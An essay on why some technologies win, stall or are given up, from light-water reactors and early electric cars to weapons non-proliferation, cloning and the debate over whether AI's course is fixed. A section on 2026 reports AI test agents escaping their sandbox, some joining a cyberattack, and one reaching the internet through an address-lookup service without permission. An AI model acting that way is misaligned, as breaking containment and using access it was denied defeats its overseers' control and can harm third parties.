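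In the late 1940s and early 1950s, engineers were considering many combinations of fuel and coolant for nuclear reactors. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, and light-water reactors are compact. The Navy paid for their development. When the US government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to show the world a peaceful use of the atom, light water was the design that was ready. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, with a reactor that began as a design for an aircraft carrier.

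In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete light-water stations at fixed prices and lost money on them, expecting to do better as they gained experience. They received many orders. European countries that had been developing gas-cooled reactors began to switch to light-water designs, France among the first.

The Navy chose light water because its reactors had to fit inside submarines, which had little to do with generating cheap electricity. The design's early lead could still last if experience makes reactors cheaper. Suppose the cost of a design falls by 10 per cent each time the number of reactors built doubles. After 32 reactors, the leading design costs about 59 per cent of what its first one did. A rival that would be 20 per cent cheaper at the same level of experience starts at 80 per cent of that first cost. Even if the leader's cost stopped falling, the rival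 would become cheaper only with its eighth reactor. Switching would eventually save money, but buyers of the first seven would pay more than they would have for the leading design.

Reactor construction costs rose over time in both the United States and France, so falling costs cannot fully explain why light-water reactors became dominant. Familiarity may have helped in other ways, since regulators had learned to license light-water reactors and utilities had learned to run them.

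It is hard to say whether a better reactor lost. Cowan cited experts who thought that gas-cooled reactors, or reactors using heavy water (which contains a heavier form of hydrogen), might have been better if they had received equal development. Britain had trouble with gas cooling. Work on its Dungeness B station began in 1965, but the station first supplied electricity in 1983. Canada did much better with heavy water. Its reactors ran very reliably and did not need enriched uranium, which suited a country without an enrichment plant. Light-water reactors did need enriched uranium, but the United States already had huge enrichment plants from its weapons programme, so light water suited American conditions for a reason besides submarines.

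The Canadian reactors do show that another design could work well for decades. Although the choice was an accident from a power company's point of view, it was hardly one from the Navy's, so someone who thinks military competition drives technology, as Dafoe does, could count this case as evidence.

### Early electric cars

In 1900 American manufacturers made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. Electric cars were quiet, clean and easy to start, while the driver of a petrol car had to turn a heavy crank that could kick back and break an arm. Within about twenty years petrol cars had almost the whole market.

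Some historians think culture played a large part in this. Manufacturers advertised electric cars to wealthy women for short trips around town, and many men came to think of them as women's cars. Some buyers liked petrol cars because they were noisy, dirty and suitable for adventures. On this account, cars could have developed differently if people had had another idea of what they were for.

The electric car's problem was its batteries. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours of energy, and an early engine might have turned 15 per cent of that into motion. A good lead battery of the time held around 25 watt-hours per kilogram, so a kilogram of petrol could move a car about as far as 72 kilograms of battery. Advertising could do little to overcome that difference. Petrol cars also became far cheaper after Ford began making the Model T in 1908, and from 1912 the electric starter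 removed the need for a hand crank.

Defenders of the cultural explanation can answer that batteries were poor partly because the car industry had stopped paying to improve them. This argument has some merit, but much of the eventual improvement came from lithium-ion batteries, which Sony first sold in 1991 for portable electronics, after decades of materials research. An electric car industry might have sped up their development, but it is hard to believe they could have been ready by 1920.

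In 2021, Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen offered a third explanation, the slow spread of electricity grids, based on thousands of American car models. They estimated that if grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, most manufacturers would probably have chosen electric cars. Drivers could buy a can of petrol at a country store, but in 1910 most American farms had no electricity. Earlier grids are a more plausible way for history to have gone differently than a change in fashion, because they would have given electric cars more customers while they were still competitive. But drivers making long trips would still have had the same reason to prefer petrol.

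Batteries therefore seem to explain most of why petrol won the market for general-purpose cars. Culture and the slow spread of electricity may have determined how completely it won and whether electric cars could have kept a large share of city driving.

### The hardware lottery

Electric cars needed a better battery, and some ideas in computing needed a suitable chip. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, described this problem in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery". An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

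Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had a practical method for training these networks and a design that worked well for images. But training is mostly multiplying big grids of numbers, and ordinary processors of the time mostly worked one step at a time, so networks large enough to be impressive were too slow to train. Other approaches to AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules, suited the available machines and programming languages much better.

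The chips that changed this were developed for video games. Drawing a moving scene requires many similar calculations, so manufacturers designed graphics processors to do them in parallel. In the 2000s researchers began using these processors for neural networks. Hooker describes a 2012 experiment in which a network running on 16,000 processor cores learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team reported doing the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

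Neural networks might have arrived later if video games had been less popular, because games created a market for cheap parallel chips. They might also have arrived sooner if someone had built such chips for another purpose in the 1980s. Several companies tried to sell parallel computers then, but the machines were expensive, and ordinary processors were improving so fast that few customers bought them. The popularity of video games seems to have affected when neural networks arrived more than whether they did, because parallel arithmetic has so many uses that someone was likely to make it cheap eventually.

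Hooker's worry about what came next is harder to dismiss. Once neural networks had won, manufacturers began designing chips especially for them, which makes the next unusual idea more expensive to try. Her example is capsule networks, which are meant to keep better track of how the parts of an image fit together but need operations that the specialised chips perform badly. Capsule networks may not be much good anyway, but a researcher who gets poor results from one can't easily tell whether the idea or the chip is at fault, and developing a new chip costs tens of millions of dollars.

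### Why some accidents last

The effects of early accidents last longest when each user needs to match other users, as railways do with their gauges. *Path Dependence* notes that new lines have nearly always copied their neighbours' gauge, even when their engineers favoured another. A railway that changes alone loses its connections, so its neighbours have to agree to change too. By contrast, a driver whose neighbours all own petrol cars can switch to an electric one alone, provided there is somewhere to charge it.

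A losing design's prospects also depend on whether it stays in use somewhere. Canada kept using and improving heavy-water reactors. Electric vehicles survived as forklifts and British milk floats, but these slow, short-range vehicles did little to improve the battery that a family car would need. That battery was developed for camcorders and telephones. Neural networks similarly benefited from chips that gamers paid for. A rival technology has a better chance of returning if another industry is improving the part it lacks. Otherwise someone has to deliberately cover its early losses, as governments later did with solar panels.

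The effects of accidents fade sooner when people can easily try the alternatives and see the results. In the Music Lab experiment, hits were more consistent among visitors who listened to more songs. A power company that wants to compare two reactors may wait twenty years for the results, and by then it has trained its staff on one of them.

Most of the losing designs were not clearly better than the winners. The evidence supports at most a small advantage for Dvorak's keyboard. Heavy-water reactors may have been as good as light-water ones, but nobody has shown that they were much better. Electric cars were worse for most purposes when they lost, and became better for many of them after batteries improved. Neural networks are the strongest example of a better idea that lost, though their advantage became clear only with better chips.

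People know about neural networks because they eventually won. A design that lost for good would never have received the money and practice needed to prove its worth. We would therefore expect few proven examples of better designs being lost, whether this happens often or hardly ever.

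## Technologies that were delayed or given up

Whichever design wins a contest, people still end up with a keyboard or a reactor. Sometimes, though, they give up a technology altogether, or at least delay it. Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that seems feasible and useful. If people often exercise such restraint, incentives leave more room for choice than determinists think.

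Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that people delayed or dropped even though many at the time thought them inevitable. In online comments, he put the number of candidate cases at about 160. He gathered publicly documented cases in an online table, rated how strong the restraint was and how far each case applies to advanced AI, and asked other researchers for comments. He called the ratings subjective and the list preliminary, so the 160 cases are still unconfirmed.

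Some of the cases are long delays. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a device that carries thread across a loom, apparently because nobody saw the opportunity before 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles. Maas also includes Tokugawa Japan's restrictions on guns, the early electric car and the slow start of neural networks.

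Some of these cases are not restraint in the strict sense of deciding to forgo a technology. Some devices were delayed because nobody had thought of them, and the electric car declined more because of poor batteries than because of the cultural preferences Maas mentions.

In other cases people considered a technology and then dropped it. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material to scatter over an enemy. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, closed a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

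Maas attributes these decisions to many causes, including fear of the risks, cost, treaties, public pressure and quarrels between officials. The causes are hard to separate. For example, he credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War, but embarrassing press reports probably mattered more. The United States stopped seeding clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail in 1972, five years before countries signed a treaty against it.

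The research group AI Impacts keeps a shorter list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, with a stricter test. A technology qualifies only if people had a strong incentive to use it and held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. The list gives only three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The group values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, so people sometimes refuse technologies that seem very valuable.

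### Nuclear weapons

The best-documented refusals concern the atomic bomb. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one (16 according to one of the two institutes that published the paper), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Maas uses a range of 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered.

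On any of these counts, most countries that considered building nuclear weapons do not have them, and most of those that gave up did so before launching a programme. About two thirds of the countries that explored the idea never acquired a weapon. Of the 17 that launched a programme, ten succeeded and seven did not.

Even so, experts had expected far more nuclear powers. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, reviews their forecasts in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it could. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was relying on a secret study that named eight countries as the next candidates. China, India, Israel and South Africa did build the bomb, but Australia,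 Germany, Japan and Sweden did not.

Of those four, Sweden came closest to having nuclear weapons. It began research in 1945 with uranium and capable physicists, and no nuclear power had promised to protect it. Declassified documents suggest that by 1965 its engineers had built most of a bomb and needed about six more months to finish it. By then the governing party had split over the question, a protest movement had grown, and trouble with the plutonium supply had raised the expected cost. The United States had refused to sell Sweden nuclear weapons and was pressing it to stop. Sweden gave up the option in 1966, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the programme in 1972.

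South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then began dismantling them in 1989, as the Cold War was ending and the white minority government's hold on power was weakening. Argentina and Brazil dropped what were probably weapons programmes after civilians replaced their military rulers.

Ukraine's case was different because it inherited Soviet weapons. According to HCSS (2025), a Dutch security research centre, Ukraine could have made the warheads part of its own programme, but would have become an international pariah. In 1994 it agreed to give them up in return for security "assurances" from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia invaded in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022, and other governments have almost certainly noticed.

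Robichaud thinks most states weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Alliances reduced the benefits, since a country under American or Soviet protection had less need for its own weapons. Export controls, sanctions and occasional air strikes made pursuing the bomb harder and riskier. He suggests that a shared norm against acquiring it may have mattered even more. But the controls came fairly late. The 1968 treaty was weak at first, and the major suppliers tightened their rules only after India's test in 1974, by which time Sweden had already stopped.

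These refusals could still be reversed. *Great Decisions* (2026), an annual briefing on foreign policy, calls non-proliferation "a voluntary act of concerted national self-restriction" that countries keep up because they feel safer with it. Some countries may be feeling less safe. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* describes persistent public support in South Korea, Poland and elsewhere for acquiring nuclear weapons or sharing an ally's.

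### Biological weapons

The United States developed and tested biological weapons for about 25 years before President Nixon unilaterally renounced them in November 1969. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so if governments had come to take them seriously, weaker countries could have more easily threatened the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

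The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat developed weapons behind a front of civilian drug and vaccine research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

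The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, so the Soviet government gave up little by signing it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. American restraint lasted anyway, mainly because Nixon thought his country was better off without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

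The Soviet Union does not seem to have gained much from its deception. Maas notes that several biological weapons programmes progressed slowly or produced less effective weapons than intended. If the Soviet weapons had given a decisive advantage, the United States might have reversed its decision after Pasechnik defected.

### Human cloning

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland in July 1996. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Scientists announced her birth the following February, and within weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people. European countries began signing a protocol against human cloning in 1998, and Britain passed a law against it in 2001. Members of the United Nations tried to negotiate a treaty but could not agree on whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 they settled for a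 nonbinding declaration.

Nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. A company linked to a religious movement announced one in 2002 but never offered proof. The delay is partly technical. In 2018, researchers in Shanghai reported cloning monkeys by Dolly's method, but they had to place 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. A similar failure rate in women would be horrifying, so the objection is ethical as well as practical.

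Gene editing suggests that the taboo on human cloning might not have held by itself. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, against the advice of most of his field. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. One small team could break that norm because the technique was fairly easy. Cloning is harder, and few people want it badly, since most would-be parents have other ways to have a child.

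### Substitutes and slow advantages

Determinists have a reply to all of these cases. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people can give up a technology if something else does the job nearly as well, or if its advantages take a long time to arrive. Countries that reject nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming gains, they think people can delay or regulate it but not forgo it. (The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.)

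They are probably right about cloning. Refusing it for thirty years has not noticeably hurt any country, so the refusal has hardly been tested.

Biological weapons partly fit this pattern too. The United States could give them up because it had a better deterrent. The Soviet Union had the same deterrent but continued its programme, so having a substitute makes restraint easier but does not guarantee it. Barnett and his co-authors claim only that restraint needs one of these conditions, which the Soviet programme does not contradict.

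Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for both sides. Barnett and colleagues count them as evidence for determinism, because nothing else is as powerful and many countries built them despite efforts to stop the spread. Yet only nine countries have them, and according to Robichaud, two dozen keep some ability to build them as a hedge. A determinist can answer that Germany and Japan had American protection as a substitute. That is fair, but it broadens "substitute" from another technology to another country's promise. Sweden had no such promise, although its leaders may have expected American help in a war.

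A country without the bomb also loses nothing from year to year unless somebody threatens it, whereas a country that refuses machines that make goods more cheaply falls a little further behind every year. None of the three cases shows whether people can give up that second sort of technology.

The nearest precedent is industrial machinery. Britain banned its export in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), also by Erdil and Besiroglu, concludes that the restrictions did not meaningfully slow the spread. But Britain was trying to keep the machines for itself, and its rivals had a strong reason to steal what was making it rich. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Britain had given the machines up too. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that technologies able to raise output tenfold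 have been very rare, so there is little record of regulating them.

### Forgotten projects and impossible ones

Any estimate of how often people show restraint is subject to two biases that push in opposite directions.

The first is that people forget technologies that nobody built. A cancelled weapon is easier to overlook than a new one, and may not be recorded at all, so Maas thinks his list is probably too short. Research on AI has the same gap. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) points out that studies of abandoned AI systems have mostly covered deployed systems and neglected those abandoned before deployment.

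Second, some abandoned technologies would never have worked. If engineers drop a nuclear-powered aircraft because its shielding is too heavy, they have given up nothing useful. Historians could mistake such a case for a real choice, but Maas worries more that they will assume an abandoned technology must have been unworkable and so overlook a real decision. The records often don't show which mistake a historian is making.

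An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose historians know of 100 proposed technologies, and people built 60 and abandoned 40. The apparent rate of restraint is 40 per cent. If another 100 abandoned proposals left no record, the true rate of abandonment is 140 out of 200, or 70 per cent. But if three quarters of the abandoned proposals could never have worked, only 35 were real choices, and people gave up 35 of 95 workable technologies, or 37 per cent. This is close to the original 40 per cent only because of the numbers in the example, and nobody knows the real ones.

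Maas's list is better evidence that restraint is possible than of how often it happens. A single sound case, such as Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, is enough to refute the claim that countries always build whatever gives them a military advantage.

### How long, and how many must agree

Barnett and his co-authors accept that technologies can be delayed, so much of the disagreement is about whether people can refuse one permanently. No historical case can prove that they can, because people who have refused a technology so far might still adopt it later. Sweden, for example, has gone eighty years without building a nuclear bomb, but it might still build one.

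Delaying a technology can lead to giving it up. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a model in which people learn about a technology's dangers both by developing it and by waiting. Development can't be undone, so going slowly today keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. This only helps if people will still be able to stop. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to stop AI development as chips and training methods spread, even if everyone by then agreed that restraint was necessary.

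Maas also separates restraint that one party chooses alone, restraint that several parties coordinate, and restraint that outsiders impose. Nixon's decision in 1969 was unilateral. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is coordinated, as are regional treaties that let neighbours reassure one another, such as the one that all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed. Israel imposed restraint on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007 by bombing their reactors.

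Coordination often fails. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers draw from this the lesson that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the lead of the states that had already tested nuclear weapons, and 191 countries have signed it. In return, the other signatories got concessions that included access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, so far unkept, that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament.

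How many parties must hold back depends on the danger. Each country that does without nuclear weapons makes the world a little safer, even if others keep theirs. But if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, nearly everyone has to hold back. If ten independent developers are each 90 per cent likely to do so, the chance that all ten will is about 35 per cent. Non-proliferation limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but some countries still built them, and the superpowers accumulated tens of thousands. It is therefore a better precedent for limiting how many countries have dangerous AI than for making sure that nobody builds it.

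### Conditions that AI meets and lacks

According to Maas, people found it easier to give up a technology unilaterally when the work was long and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker for AI. Robichaud adds that nuclear inspectors know which materials to look for and what a safe civilian reactor looks like, but there is no agreement on which AI activities are unsafe.

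AI resembles nuclear technology most in its need for scarce equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments could monitor advanced AI chips largely because so few places can make them. This may not last. *The Closing Window* notes that smaller countries are acquiring chips quickly and that companies keep publishing ways to train models across scattered computers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) stresses that tens of firms in many countries develop AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology is.

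| Condition | Where it helped | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to sell until the work is finished | Nuclear-powered aircraft | No, since companies sell each generation of models |
| One institution in control | American biological weapons | No, although only a few companies lead |
| Public aversion | Human cloning, nuclear power | Partly |
| A scarce input that inspectors can track | Nuclear weapons | Partly, while few factories make advanced chips |
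| Agreement on what is dangerous | Nuclear weapons | Not yet |
| A substitute, or protection by an ally | American biological weapons, the German and Japanese bombs | For some uses, but not for AI in general |

### Restraint in 2026

AI companies and governments added to this record in 2026. In July, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a closed environment for unreleased models, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest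 planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The second pause came soon afterwards. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent with no permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

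OpenAI reported that these pauses were very costly and delayed its research, and it now uses extra computing power to monitor its models, equal to about 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored. It also paused alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how its rival Anthropic held that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. So a leading company can stop for a week or two despite competitive pressure. But OpenAI was repairing its own security after its own accidents, much as an airline grounds a faulty plane, and it has since released Astra. The pauses are therefore little evidence of whether it would give up a profitable model that worked as intended.

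Anthropic had already moved away from unilateral restraint. In February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and the organisers of a November statement against the company cited that decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Companies can withdraw voluntary promises, and are most likely to do so when keeping them would hurt their business. Anthropic might still stop if its competitors did. It called for a global pause in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

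In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorsed joint action by companies and governments. A month later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. These are requests for ways to coordinate restraint, which do not yet exist.

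Voters have been more willing to oppose data centres. On 3 November Americans voted on 41 local measures about them in ten states and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). AI therefore faces some public aversion, the condition that Maas had found weak. But opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and pollution, and a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another. AI Impacts describes how local opposition to nuclear power grew into national movements. If the same happens with data centres, the votes could slow AI considerably, even though few people cast them for that purpose.

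Congress could do more than any town, but it has not acted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals, each of which would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to restraining development itself, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. Even if it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas OpenAI's two pauses began about two months apart.

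## The dispute over whether AI's course is already fixed

If Barnett and colleagues are right, these pauses, bills and votes can at most delay advanced AI. Their October 2025 essay for Mechanize compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They expect much the same technologies to arrive in much the same order, whatever anyone chooses now.

The three founders argue that people discover technologies rather than design them, because each depends on earlier ones and tends to appear soon after it becomes possible. In their view, nobody can prevent the development of a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as AI that can do every job would. They conclude that people can choose only whether such AI comes sooner or later, and they would like it sooner because they expect enormous benefits.

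Mechanize stands to gain if people believe this argument, which is a good reason to check it carefully but doesn't make any part of it false.

### How well the argument holds up

Barnett and colleagues support the claim about discovery mostly with simultaneous inventions, such as the telephone, and similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish. At best, this evidence shows that discoveries come in a rough order. In an example from AI, they use the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

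Two years is a short gap, but OpenAI had already bet on making its models larger. The example shows how long a company took when it was trying hard, not how long it would have taken if nobody had been. Nvidia's revenue also depends partly on choices, since AI companies decide how many chips to buy.

The claim that people can't hold back a decisive advantage has some historical support. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. China, however, kept the secret of making silk from spreading west for centuries, although anyone who learned it could have made a fortune, and the Byzantine Empire then guarded the secret for centuries more. But silk was a luxury, and kingdoms could defend themselves without it. Like cloning and nuclear weapons, these cases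 don't show whether people can refuse a technology that would make them much richer every year.

Barnett and his co-authors argue that full automation would be that sort of technology by comparing two ways of cleaning a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of people cleaning limits how many rooms get cleaned. Robots that work alone remove this limit, because a factory can make a thousand of them. Barnett and his co-authors conclude that machines that replace people will eventually beat tools that assist them, and that any country that refuses AI will fall far behind.

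That is convincing for cleaning rooms, but a country could automate nearly everything and still reserve some jobs for people, such as judging criminal trials. A lot depends on whether such a rule lowers the country's output by a fixed percentage or slows its growth every year. If keeping human judges makes a country 5 per cent poorer than a rival without them, and the gap never widens, it could probably tolerate the loss. But if a ban on automated research cuts its growth from 10 per cent a year to 5 per cent, after twenty years its economy is only about 39 per cent of the size of its rival's. Competition puts far more pressure on the research ban than on the rule about judges, so the argument for "full" automation is weaker than the argument for extensive automation.

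The conclusion that people can only hasten or delay AI is the weakest part of the argument, because how an inevitable outcome comes about also matters. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, illustrates this with the end of the British Empire. It argues that America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually. America broke away quickly, while Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully. India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The reply also points out that plenty of water never reaches the valley, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years.

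Even if automation were inevitable, that would not make it desirable to hurry either. Barnett wrote earlier in 2025 that he saw about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a century. He expects people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead, and he has argued that delay would lead to deaths that faster medical progress could prevent. These are reasons to weigh against the risks, but they do not depend on automation being inevitable.

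The founders also implicitly concede that people's choices affect when automation arrives. If a start-up's engineers can bring it forward, a government could presumably change the timing too.

### Changing the order

Luke Drago wrote the most detailed reply, *Technocalvinism*, and named the view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before anyone is born. Drago, too, has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each work for one person.

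He accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones, but argues that people at a given stage can still choose what to work on next. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," he says, and tools for attacking computers likewise don't have to come before tools for defending them.

Drago also has a good answer to the claim that people can refuse a technology only when it has a substitute, which is that they may be able to create one. Renewable energy was a poor substitute for fossil fuels for a long time, and it became a good one because governments and investors funded it while it could not compete.

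Drago doesn't show that they can do this for full automation. He hopes AI tools for assisting workers will find more customers, improve faster and stay competitive, but admits he can't guarantee his approach will work. Companies that sell replacements for workers also learn from experience, and he was writing when AI agents were much weaker than they are now. His other example of steering, the Moon landings, shows that people can push a technology far ahead of its time and then fail to keep it going. The landings gave integrated circuits an early market, but after 1972 nobody landed on the Moon again for at least half a century.

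Drago's most serious charge is that nobody could refute the Mechanize argument, because its supporters can say that any technology people developed offered a decisive advantage and that any they didn't develop lacked one. This is a fair complaint about how the essay handles history, but it doesn't quite defeat the argument, because someone could estimate a technology's advantage before seeing whether people adopt it. For instance, a prediction that companies will automate a job within ten years of machines becoming cheaper than workers could turn out to be wrong, though Barnett and colleagues do not offer a prediction with a date.

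### Petrov's decision

Ilija Lichkovski objects that a few people and moments have had enormous effects on history. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, but he correctly judged that the alarm was false. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface.

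Lichkovski thinks Petrov probably saved civilisation. It is hard to be that confident, because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide to launch, and ground radar would have shown no missiles. But Lichkovski's argument requires only a real chance of war. Barnett and his co-authors claim that the course of civilisation as a whole is fixed, which can't be true if one officer's mistake might have led to a nuclear war.

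The example is weaker against their claim about technology, because Petrov's decision affected whether anyone would use the missiles, not whether anyone would invent them. Lichkovski replies that many turning points together make histories drift further apart. That is only true if nothing pulls them back together. For example, a marble in a bowl will still come to rest at the bottom after many nudges.

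He also notes that the United States has struggled to build high-speed railways, which other countries have run for decades. This shows that a rich country can go without a useful technology for a long time. But Americans can fly or drive instead, so this case fits the exception for technologies with substitutes.

### Learning to coordinate

Jan Kulveit, who studies how AI could gradually take power away from people, makes a different objection. He agrees that humanity is currently bad at acting together, but he thinks it could get better. A civilisation able to make and keep collective decisions could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless.

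The Mechanize argument has a gap because it projects present levels of competition forward indefinitely. Competition is partly a result of institutions, and people have changed institutions before.

The trouble is that coordination takes time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first nuclear explosion, and that was one of the more successful efforts. One sceptic told Kulveit that the change he hopes for might take centuries, while AI's effects will arrive within decades. AI could help people coordinate faster, but the companies best placed to build such tools are also racing to develop AI. And a civilisation that had learned to coordinate might decide to build the technology anyway.

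### Reactions to what people expect

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that many AI scenarios treat people as onlookers. He mainly criticizes two accounts of a slow loss of human control, one of which is by Kulveit and several co-authors. Kulveit is himself a critic of determinism, but in Jedlička's view he is also something of a determinist.

Jedlička stresses that people act on what they believe is coming. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it long before it can. He imagines workers and companies that depend on AI forming one political bloc, and people who have lost work or independence forming another. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when such reactions are strong enough to redirect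 AI's development. People's reactions to a prediction of superhuman AI could then prevent it from coming true.

The belief that automation is unstoppable could also be partly self-fulfilling, because an engineer who holds it has less reason to refuse a job automating things.

Jedlička identifies ways in which AI's course could branch, but he doesn't say when any of them would be strong enough to matter, and he acknowledges that his framework is not a complete predictive model. His own historical examples are discouraging. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but factories and farms mechanised anyway. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to develop and adopt AI differently. That might preserve some variety, but it also leaves each of them with rivals, and Barnett and his co-authors think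 rivalry will force everyone to automate.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that fatalism is common on all sides of the AI debate. They compared one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate technology; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns against AI's present harms. They found that each text presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy.

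But a prediction that includes "unless" is not fatalistic. A doctor who says that a patient will die unless they have surgery is not a fatalist. All three camps think that people can change the outcome, which the Mechanize founders deny. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they warn that presenting a single remedy as the only option hides the others.

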